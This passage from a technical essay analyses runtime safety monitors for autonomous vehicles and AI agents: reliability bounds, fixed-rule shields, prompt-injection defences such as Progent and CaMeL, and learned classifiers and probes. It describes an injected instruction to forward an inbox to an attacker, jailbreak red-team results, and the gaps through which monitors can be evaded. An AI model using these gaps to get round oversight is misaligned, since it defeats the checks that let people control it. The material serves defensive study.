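rate of missed failures ≤ M + F · q,

where M is the rate of failures due to parts that the system and the monitor share, and F is the rate of the system's other dangerous failures. In the fleet of cars that has 10 dangerous failures per million hours, 3 come from glare or dirt on the camera. If a possibly perfect monitor reads the same camera, the bound is 3 + 7 · 0.01 = 3.07 per million hours. Further proofs about the monitor could remove at most 0.07 of this, while a separate radar could remove most of the 3.

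### When the assessor's beliefs are linked

The bound assumes that pA and q are known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these can depend on each other. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the problem and trust B less as well. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the problem is easy, with pA = 0.0002 and q = 0.002, or difficult, with pA = 0.0018 and q = 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, 64% more than the product of the averages.

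Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults that defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They argue that hard demands give the assessor no reason to link the two beliefs, since q concerns the whole program and not any one demand. Only a common cause does. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · pA · q.

Littlewood and Rushby set C at 1 in 100,000, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults, which doubles the bound to 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels until pA and q are each 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000. Nuclear assessors might accept that, but it falls far short of what aviation requires. Littlewood and Rushby suggest either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that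 C is too crude because it mixes real common causes with mere uncertainty.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give a method that doesn't require knowing how the beliefs are linked. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is below 1 in 10,000. If both limits hold, the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most 15% (5% + 10%), however closely the beliefs are linked, so the assessor can be 85% confident in the result. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule doesn't give a probability of failure, because it doesn't show how bad the system might be in the remaining 15% of cases.

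These refinements weaken the fourth premise but don't overturn it, because a possibly perfect monitor still supports a stronger claim than an ordinary one does, though not as strong as the simple product would imply.

### False stops need a stricter standard

Only the monitor can cause a false stop, so the rarity of the system's own failures doesn't help here. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for false stops is

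rate of false stops ≤ M₂ + F₂ · q₂.

Here q₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, F₂ is its rate of false stops if it is imperfect, and M₂ covers false stops due to shared parts. To get the total risk, they multiply each of the two rates by the cost of the corresponding failure and add the results.

For missed failures, a q of 1 in 1,000 greatly reduces the risk because it multiplies a rate that is already low. If false stops are expensive, the monitor may need a q₂ as low as one in a million. But if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would falsely stop the system no more than once in 1,000 hours, a q₂ of 1 in 1,000 is enough, because multiplying the two gives one in a million per hour.

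For a learned monitor that is known to make some false stops, q₂ is 1, and its rate of false stops is the rate measured in testing. That may be acceptable for an agent whose false stops delay a user by ten seconds, but it may not be in an aircraft or on a motorway.

### A perfect monitor of the wrong condition

In May 1997 an American Airlines A300 stalled several times. While the pilots were trying to recover, a monitor wrongly registered a data bus failure and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked their instrument displays. The monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the incident.

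Their other example is an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines ran out of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer in charge of the fuel pumps gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer was set to discard that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms, and it did not register the faulty computer as failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

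These cases support an objection to the whole idea of perfection, which is only as good as the condition the monitor checks. Its effect on the bound is easy to calculate. If the condition fails to cover a share s of A's dangerous failures, then

P(system fails) ≤ pA · (q + s).

Yang and Wang's written rule, for example, did not cover 2 of the pedestrian detector's 31 failures. With s = 2/31 and the earlier values of pA and q, the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.000075. Most of the remaining risk comes from failures the specification does not cover, so a better proof of the code would hardly reduce it.

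Littlewood and Rushby accept the objection and recommend taking the condition a monitor checks from the system's safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, instead of from the requirements of a single component. In the A340, for example, a monitor could have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. It would have detected the problem much earlier than a low-fuel warning, probably with few false alarms. They also treat how well the condition matches the real danger as a matter of reliability, which engineers have to estimate separately because it varies by situation.

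A learned monitor has the same problem. Its training examples implicitly define what counts as dangerous, so an engineer cannot read the definition and find the gap. But examples may capture a danger that nobody has managed to put into words. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for general-purpose agents. The premise that a monitor must be fully specified therefore excludes some of the monitors that these agents most need.

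### Why the bound gives a learned monitor no credit

Evidence of perfection comes from explicit requirements and a design that engineers can inspect, and Rushby notes that machine learning offers neither, only training data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, that assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning.

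Developers of most learned monitors have already seen them fail. A classifier that misses 1 dangerous command in 100 is certainly imperfect, so q = 1 and the bound is pA, the same as with no monitor. A fixed-rule monitor with a 1% chance of containing a fault has q = 0.01, so its bound is a hundred times lower, even though the two 1% figures look similar.

The classifier may still prevent most accidents, but its developer has to show this by measuring coverage, which takes many trials. Establishing 99% coverage with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch about 300 dangerous failures in a row. If the agent it watches fails dangerously once in 1,000 tasks, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 tasks, as many as testing the agent and the monitor together would take. The developer can speed this up by provoking failures, but then has to argue that the monitor catches natural failures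 as reliably as provoked ones.

Zhao and colleagues relax the standard of perfection in a way that might seem to let learned monitors back in. They start from a weakness in the original idea. Suppose a component passes a very large number of tests. It may be perfect, or it may have a fault that shows up extremely rarely, and the tests can't tell these apart. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successes doesn't increase confidence in perfection. They therefore define a *quasi-perfect* component as one whose failure probability is below some tiny number ε. A reactor's protection channel might face two demands a year for 50 years. With ε = 1 in 10,000, it would have a 99% chance of getting through all 100 without a failure. The bound becomes

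P(system fails) ≤ ε · (1 − q) + pA · q,

where q is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

This definition does not exclude learned monitors. But with pA = 0.001 and q = 0.01, an ε of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.00011, which is no better than ε. To get close to the original 0.00001, ε has to be about 0.000001, and showing that by testing alone takes 3 million failure-free trials. Quasi-perfection therefore helps mainly when design analysis gives strong grounds for confidence, which learned monitors usually lack.

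Rushby himself has sketched a learned monitor. It would build a compact representation of the training inputs and check whether each new input is close to one of them. He added that he had no evidence that it worked.

### Proofs about small neural networks

The most direct objection to the sixth premise is that engineers can prove properties of some neural networks. Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and its output follows a linear equation in each case, so a verifier can examine the cases one by one.

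A learned braking monitor might have a single unit that takes the speed v in metres per second and the distance d in metres, and outputs h = max(0, 3v − d). The monitor brakes if h is greater than 5. To prove that it always brakes when v is at least 15 and d is at most 20, a verifier looks for a counterexample within these limits where h is 5 or less. If the unit is on, h = 3v − d, so 3v would have to be at most d + 5, which is at most 25. If the unit is off, 3v would have to be at most d, which is at most 20. Both cases are impossible, because a speed of at least 15 makes 3v at least 45. The monitor therefore brakes at every speed and distance in the range, which testing could not show because there are infinitely many combinations.

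Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units may produce about a billion. Good tools eliminate large groups of cases at once, but at worst the work still grows exponentially. De Niz describes two such tools. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Its developers applied it to neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Verisig, from 2019, deals with a network that controls a physical system. It translates the network into the kind of equations engineers use for the physical system, so existing tools can calculate which states the two can reach together. This is closer to what a monitor needs because it covers where the vehicle may end up, not just what the network outputs.

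Large networks are hard to verify, and it is also hard to state exactly what a learned monitor must detect. The inputs to the braking monitor are a speed and a distance, so engineers can write down when it must brake. A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula for all the grids that show a pedestrian. A verifier can still prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes in brightness don't alter the answer, but a detector with this property can still consistently miss the pedestrian. A language model that judges whether an email discloses a secret has the same problem, because nobody can write a formula for all the emails that do.

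*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) presents a way to learn and verify monitors for systems whose sensors reveal their state only in part. The method applies to systems that engineers can describe with a hidden Markov model, which gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states and of each observation in each state. The paper treats the monitor itself as safety-critical and therefore in need of extensive validation. The verification depends on the model, so if the real sensors behave differently in fog than the model assumes, a monitor that meets its specification may still miss the danger.

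The sixth premise is therefore too broad. A small learned network could be "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense if its inputs are physical quantities and it has a complete specification and a proof. Most learned monitors do not qualify because they lack a specification or a proof, but a large hand-written program may also lack both. The exception is narrow in practice, because engineers who can completely specify the right answer can often program it directly. A network may still be useful if it is faster or uses less memory than the program.

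### What each form can claim

The bound applies in full to the strong form, but only for dangers that engineers can detect without a trained model. In the middle form, learned sensing adds its own misses to those of the specification. Suppose a second neural detector supplies the distance to a possibly perfect braking rule, and overlooks 5% of the obstacles that the driving software overlooks. With the earlier figures, the bound is 0.001 · (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.00006, and five-sixths of it comes from the detector. The written rule makes the braking decision easy to trust, but the safety claim still depends mostly on the detector's measured miss rate.

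The weak form suits language-model agents best. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checks on such systems will usually involve more AI, although traditional software can check some tasks. A company could, for example, fit a fixed gate that blocks any payment above a set amount and any command that deletes a backup, and add a learned monitor for everything else. The learned monitor may stop actions that the gate would allow, including some harmless ones, but it cannot approve an action that the gate blocks. The company can then apply the bound to large payments and deleted backups. Only the learned monitor could stop the agent from sending a confidential document to a stranger, so for that risk the company has to rely on the monitor's measured coverage.

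## What fixed-rule monitors can and cannot watch

A fixed-rule monitor can guard against a danger only if a sensor or a record shows when the danger is near. For example, a payment limit works because every payment record includes the amount. Engineers can write such rules in several ways, from a single formula for stopping distance to a complete map of safe states. All these rules need trustworthy inputs, and for many dangers only a trained model can provide them.

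### From a speed limit to a barrier function

The simplest rule is an envelope, a formula that marks off the permitted combinations of a few quantities. In the braking example, the formula gave the distance a car needs at a certain speed. Engineers can also solve it for the speed. If the monitor reliably sees obstacles up to a distance D, the car may drive no faster than

v = √((aτ)² + 2aD) − aτ.

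With the same brakes, which decelerate at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, a monitor with a sensing range of 40 m allows a maximum speed of 20.2 m/s. If fog cuts the range to 20 m, the limit falls to 13.8 m/s.

An envelope judges one moment at a time, but many rules concern the order and timing of events. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within 0.1 seconds" to ordinary logic. One example from Yang and Wang requires that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 s:

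G((distance < 30 and pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8)).

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 s". A code generator turns the formula into a small program that runs beside the detector. For every camera frame, the program tests each condition and stores the result in a buffer sized to the rule's time window. To check that confidence is high in 90% of frames over one second, at 20 frames a second, it needs 20 slots and raises an alarm when more than two of them hold a failure. The work per frame stays constant, and Yang and Wang's checker used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed. However, the grace period delays the alarm, and the car keeps moving until the checker can confirm a violation.

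Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, translated parts of the UK Highway Code into checks of this kind. One tests whether there is enough clear road ahead when a car enters the opposite lane to overtake. Another could test whether a car has been indicating for five seconds when it crosses into an exit lane. They point out that many driving rules are vague or conflict with each other. Some also depend on what the driver or driving software intends, which a checker can't determine from the car's position.

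Checking a temporal rule may reveal a mistake only after the mistake is irreversible. A *shield* prevents this by blocking any action after which harm could become unavoidable. Engineers start with a model that lists the system's possible states, the actions available in each, and where each action may lead. They first mark the harmful states. Then they mark every state in which all available actions may lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of it.

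Suppose a warehouse robot moves towards the edge of a loading dock at up to 3 squares per step, and can change its speed by only 1 between steps. It is moving at 2 squares per step, has 5 free squares ahead, and proposes to speed up to 3. That would leave it 2 free squares, but it would have to move at least 2 squares on the next step and at least 1 on the step after that, so it would fall off. The shield therefore blocks the proposal, even though the robot would stay on the dock for two more steps. It lets the robot continue at 2, because the remaining 3 squares are enough to slow down in. A shield for a more complicated system quickly becomes too large to compute, since ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states. A shield also protects only against what its model includes, so a robot that slides on a wet floor could still fall.

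*Control barrier functions* do a similar job for quantities that vary continuously, without a list of states. The designers choose a function h of the system's state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. If the inequality always holds, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

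For a car that must stay 2 m away from a wall, let h = d − 2, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces d, so dh/dt = −v, and the inequality becomes

v ≤ α(d − 2).

With α = 0.4 per second, the limit is 15 m/s at 39.5 m, 4 m/s at 12 m and zero at 2 m. If the driving software commands 10 m/s at 12 m, the monitor reduces this to 4 m/s. It passes any slower command through unchanged, so it intervenes more gently than full braking at a threshold would.

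This simple version assumes that the car can change its speed instantly. Following the limit down from 15 m/s takes a deceleration of αv = 6 m/s², which is the most the brakes can deliver. From 20 m/s it would take 8 m/s², so the car could not brake hard enough to stay within the limit. Designers of real systems therefore include the speed in h, which makes a suitable function harder to find.

### How a monitor would recognise a red light

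In a 2017 mailing-list discussion, the engineer Les Chambers suggested that AI systems should copy the abort programs of chemical plants, which are simple programs, written by a separate team, that shut the plant down when it becomes unsafe. Crocker (2017), in *Validating AI driven systems*, replied that it is hard to give such a monitor good enough inputs of its own. A monitor that stops a car at a red light has to recognise the light, and the driving software may already use a neural network for that. A thermometer measures a reactor's temperature directly, but no comparable instrument detects red lights. A camera measures brightness and colour, but brake lights, shop signs and signals for other lanes can also be red.

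*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for runtime rules and reports that such rules made simulated cars obey traffic law in every scenario tested. But some rules still depend on the car's perception. For example, a rule can be triggered by an event called "red_light_detected". If the car doesn't detect the light, the event doesn't occur and the rule never applies.

Most dangers have a part that instruments can measure and a part that somebody has to interpret:

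| Danger | What a fixed rule can use | What it would have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Flying into the ground | Altitude, position, terrain map | Very little |
| Hitting an obstacle | Distance and speed | Whether the object is a rock or a paper bag |
| Drug overdose from a pump | Dose per hour | Whether this patient tolerates the usual dose |
| Overspending | Amount, recipient, running total | Whether the purchase makes sense |
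| Running a red light | Position of the light on a map | Colour of the signal for this lane |
| A pedestrian stepping out | Position and speed | The pedestrian's intention |
| Harmful advice | Length, recipient, forbidden words | Meaning, and what the reader will do with it |

Designers can sometimes avoid interpretation by assuming the worst. A monitor does not need to infer a pedestrian's intention if it assumes the pedestrian could be anywhere they can reach before the car stops, but such a car would brake beside every crowded pavement. Designers can also change the surroundings. If traffic lights transmitted their colour by radio, a monitor could make the car obey them without using a camera, though only at junctions with a transmitter.

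### Detecting obstacles without a neural network

Fixed rules are promising for obstacle detection, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the software failed to detect a vehicle or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored her. Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to determine only how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks.

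Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Their example lidar sends out 64 beams, one above the other. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit points at about the same height, whereas on the back of a lorry one point is almost directly above the other. The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points and registers an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. Because the algorithm relies only on geometry, they could derive how tall an object must be to guarantee its detection at a given distance. With this lidar, that height was under half a metre at every distance up to 75 m.

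The guarantee holds only if the beams return to the sensor, which they may not do in fog, rain or smoke, or from a very dark or transparent surface. An object 75 m away must also be at least about 17 cm wide. Finally, at least one beam must hit the ground in front of the object, which rules out anything within 6.7 m of the car unless extra sensors cover that area.

Bansal and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo had recorded. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with Waymo's labels counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two pieces. Many of the 7,565 cases are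 the same objects in successive frames. If the cases were independent, finding no misses would imply a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence. Because they are not, the test supports a much weaker claim, and the geometric proof is better evidence where its conditions hold.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) made the algorithm part of a monitor. The monitor compares its own list of obstacles with that of the driving software, and brakes if the software has missed one on a collision course. A speed envelope like the one above then gives the highest speed at which the car can always stop, which was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) in the paper's simulation. This figure implies that the monitor could guarantee detection of the back of a car only up to about 21 m away, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The paper assumes a delay of 0.01 s, but the measured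 worst-case computing times add up to about 0.05 s, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. The brake delay of 0.3 s from the earlier example would lower it to 15.7 m/s.

The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary car at different speeds and from different distances. In a third of them, they deleted the stationary car from the driving software's output. In those runs, the monitor did as well as a car that braked from the first moment when the speed was below the limit, but there were more collisions above it.

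The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a car that pulls out from a side street. The monitor can only brake, not steer. It also does not intervene once the driving software has registered an obstacle, even if the car is about to hit it, because swerving to avoid a deer, for example, may cause a worse crash. The proof doesn't cover the later steps of the algorithm, which group points into objects and filter out false alarms.

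### Making the controller supply the evidence

Snow causes trouble for a monitor like this because lidar beams bounce off snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes whenever 10% of the beams return early will stop for snow, while one that waits for 90% will miss a motorcycle. A program that tells snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem but might be too complicated to verify. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) conclude that an ordinary monitor for an autonomous car can't be verifiable, catch most dangers and avoid false stops all at once.

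Their solution makes use of the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller, which may use machine learning, has to prove to the monitor that its next action is safe. It removes the snow and sends the monitor a *certificate*, a selection of lidar points that shows the lane ahead is clear. The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so the controller can choose among real measurements but can't invent any. The monitor then checks that:

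- every point is at least a stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the whole lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

If the largest allowed gap is 20 cm both horizontally and vertically, any nearby object wider and taller than that would block at least one beam and produce a point that is too close. If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and leaves out its points, the missing points create a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

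The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, although all but 98 of the controller's lines belong to general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. An automatic prover confirmed the reasoning about gaps for up to about 100 points. They also tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti, and it stopped the car when they altered the controller to ignore the cables.

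These tests show that the idea works, but not how often it would fail on a road. The test car's lidar points were not yet signed, though the researchers found that signing and checking 100 of them takes only 1.4 milliseconds. The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a falling rock, and it may miss a tall, very thin pole. If a bug makes the controller produce a bad certificate, the car can stop needlessly on an empty road. And a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not produce any evidence for the monitor to check.

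Jackson and colleagues extended the method to cameras by defining a certificate for lane markings. The controller submits an image and the curves it has identified as lane edges. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel, the right distance apart and in line with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several errors, but a check took 0.18 s and nobody has verified the code. Compliance with red lights would be harder to check. A controller could submit an image of a green light, but on a road without signals it would have to prove that there is no light to obey. The monitor would probably need a reliable map of every traffic light.

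### Rules for tool calls and data

Sensing is easier with software agents, because a tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, such as a file path or an amount, in a fixed format. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule runs before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky programming tasks, and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for simulated household robots, those rules caught 71% of the hazards, and about 4% of the actions they flagged were harmless.

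Some AgentSpec rules are less fixed than they look. A person or program must still interpret a message to decide whether it meets a condition such as "contains_sensitive_info". One of the responses a rule can trigger has a language model examine its own plan, and models rate their own work too favourably.

Many agent guards target *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that a written policy doesn't explicitly allow. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

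A language model drafts the policy and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether each change would allow any new tool call. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, a person or an automatic setting must approve it. Even if the attacker's message fools the model into proposing access to outgoing email, the agent doesn't get that access without approval.

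Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained useful for ordinary tasks, and that only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The approver's setting matters, though, because if it refuses every expansion, the agent can't finish Alice's list, and if it accepts every expansion, the attacker's request goes through as well. The benchmarks also don't test for the agent's own mistakes.

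CaMeL, another system from 2025, controls where data may go. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels data by origin and checks the labels before each tool call. A rule could then forbid sending a contract to an address that came from an incoming email, however convincing the email was. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three earlier defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. The paper extends the approach to groups of agents, where an instruction hidden in a database can pass from one agent to the next.

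The checker can be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that the flexibility of the language used for plans, a subset of Python, makes it hard to prove where data will flow, and recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

### Three commands

**Deleting a directory** is easy to check if the agent has to use a delete tool that states the path. The rule can allow deletion only inside the project folder, and only if a backup from the past hour exists. A rule that searches the agent's commands for "rm", the usual delete command, is much less reliable, because the agent can write and run a script that deletes the files. It is better to enforce the rule through the operating system's permissions, since every deletion has to pass through them. No rule of this kind can check whether the files are valuable, but this matters less if there is a backup.

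**Sending a payment** suits fixed rules best. A monitor can limit each payment to $100 and the daily total to $300, and allow payments only to accounts on an approved list. Without the daily limit, an agent could send $990 in ten payments of $99. The list should contain account numbers rather than names because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a user may know more than one Bob. With these rules, an agent that an attacker has completely fooled can lose no more than $300 a day, and only to approved accounts. The monitor still can't detect an invoice for goods that never arrived.

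**Posting a persuasive message** is hard to check with a fixed rule. The rule can limit the number of posts, restrict the audience or require a person's approval, but whether the text is honest or manipulative depends on its meaning. A list of forbidden phrases would miss paraphrases and block journalists who quote the phrases. In Progent's example, the policy fixes who receives the Slack message but doesn't restrict its text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't address attacks on an agent's text output. An agent could also get around the other two rules by persuading an employee to delete the directory or make the payment, because no tool call for either action would reach the gate.

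## Learned monitors and how well they work

Engineers train a learned monitor on examples instead of writing out the condition it should detect. The monitor can then make a reasonable attempt at judgments that no fixed rule can make, such as whether a message is manipulative or a camera image looks unusual. It turns its input into a score and triggers when the score passes a threshold. Designs differ mainly in what the monitor reads, which may be the monitored system's inputs, its outputs, its internal activity or a record of its reasoning and actions.

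### Unfamiliar images and likely mistakes

Neural networks tend to make more mistakes on data unlike their training data, so some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy, which reflects how varied the pixels are. It rejects an image if any of these four values is extreme compared with those of the training images, for example in the outermost 1%. Because the monitor doesn't use the network's answer, it may reject an unusual image that the network reads correctly or accept an ordinary one that the network gets wrong.

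Other monitors are designed to predict the network's mistakes directly. They may use its confidence score, check whether a detected object disappears and reappears from frame to frame, or use the network's internal values. For the landing network, the researchers collected the values just before the output each time the network correctly found a runway in training. They clustered these values and drew a box around each cluster. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

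The researchers tested both monitors together with a fixed rule that used position and attitude data to check whether the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as dangerous if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one.

| Monitor | Dangerous images accepted (% of all images) | Safe images rejected (% of all images) |
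|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Error predictor | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have left 12.0% dangerous, not much worse than the 10.5% left by the monitors. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without a monitor. The error predictor was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected were dangerous. The figure was 21% for the unfamiliar-input detector, about the same as for random rejection. The paper concludes that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

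The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input detector rejected all of these, while the error predictor caught only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points. The error predictor relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also distorts. But the unfamiliar-input detector also rejected many images that the network got right. In the thickest fog, these made up 66.6% of all images, while the dangerous images it let through made up only 1.2%. It also missed most of the network's errors under medium frosted-glass blur, catching only 6.0 of 38.6 percentage points.

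### Danger a few steps ahead

A monitor can also learn how situations develop over time. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The aircraft's cameras show the vehicles' positions only roughly. From the sequence of observations, the monitor estimates the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, and triggers if that probability exceeds a threshold.

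The monitor learns a hidden Markov model of the scene, but records each probability as a range. Suppose a vehicle at a certain spot drove onto the runway in 1 out of 10 cases in the training data. An ordinary model would record 10%, whereas the robust version might record 2% to 40% and use whichever value in that range makes a collision most likely. More data narrows the range, so the monitor's risk estimates are most conservative where it has the least data.

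Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal monitor that used the true probabilities. In nearly all the smaller tests, the robust monitors overestimated the risk and so missed fewer hazards than the ideal monitor, while false alarms stayed modest. Ordinary Markov models underestimated the risk in almost half the cases on a typical benchmark. Monitors that learned directly from the data, without a model of the system, did much worse.

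The method requires engineers to know which states the system can be in and which changes between them are possible. The robust monitor's main failure came in a test where the researchers had withheld some of this information. All the tests were simulations, and the method worked poorly on the largest. For one airport model, the computation had not finished after 12 hours, and on another, every monitor was far from the ideal.

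### Classifiers for requests and answers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to block requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for each topic. The researchers added translations and paraphrases, then trained two classifiers on the results.

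The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The researchers set a limit on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most harmful attempts within that limit.

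The researchers first tested a very strict version. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a method that worked on all ten, but this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One report initially looked like a complete success. The classifier had flagged the output, but a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens before the system stopped it.

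A less strict version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of the attempts that the researchers generated automatically for ten questions. The model's own safety training blocked 14%. Real attackers may make other kinds of attempts. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a rough estimate because it amounts to only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

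*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor, judges each answer together with the request. The paper found this more robust, but running the full classifier on everything took 50% more compute. A monitor that needs much less compute therefore screens all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

### Probes inside the model

The monitor that needs little compute is a *linear probe*. As a language model generates text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Engineers fit the weights using exchanges already labelled harmful or harmless. The probe averages its score over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it.

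A probe uses activations the model already has to compute, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. In the complete system, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system then used a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block them.

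Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used 3.5% as much compute as the previous system. The refusal rate fell from 0.38%, but a later build of the old design already refused only 0.073%, so the new design's improvement is smaller than that drop suggests.

In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system, testers found one method that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. They had found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts on the old system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 methods on average, with about a 12% chance of producing no more than one. The new system clearly costs less, but the evidence that it is more robust is only suggestive.

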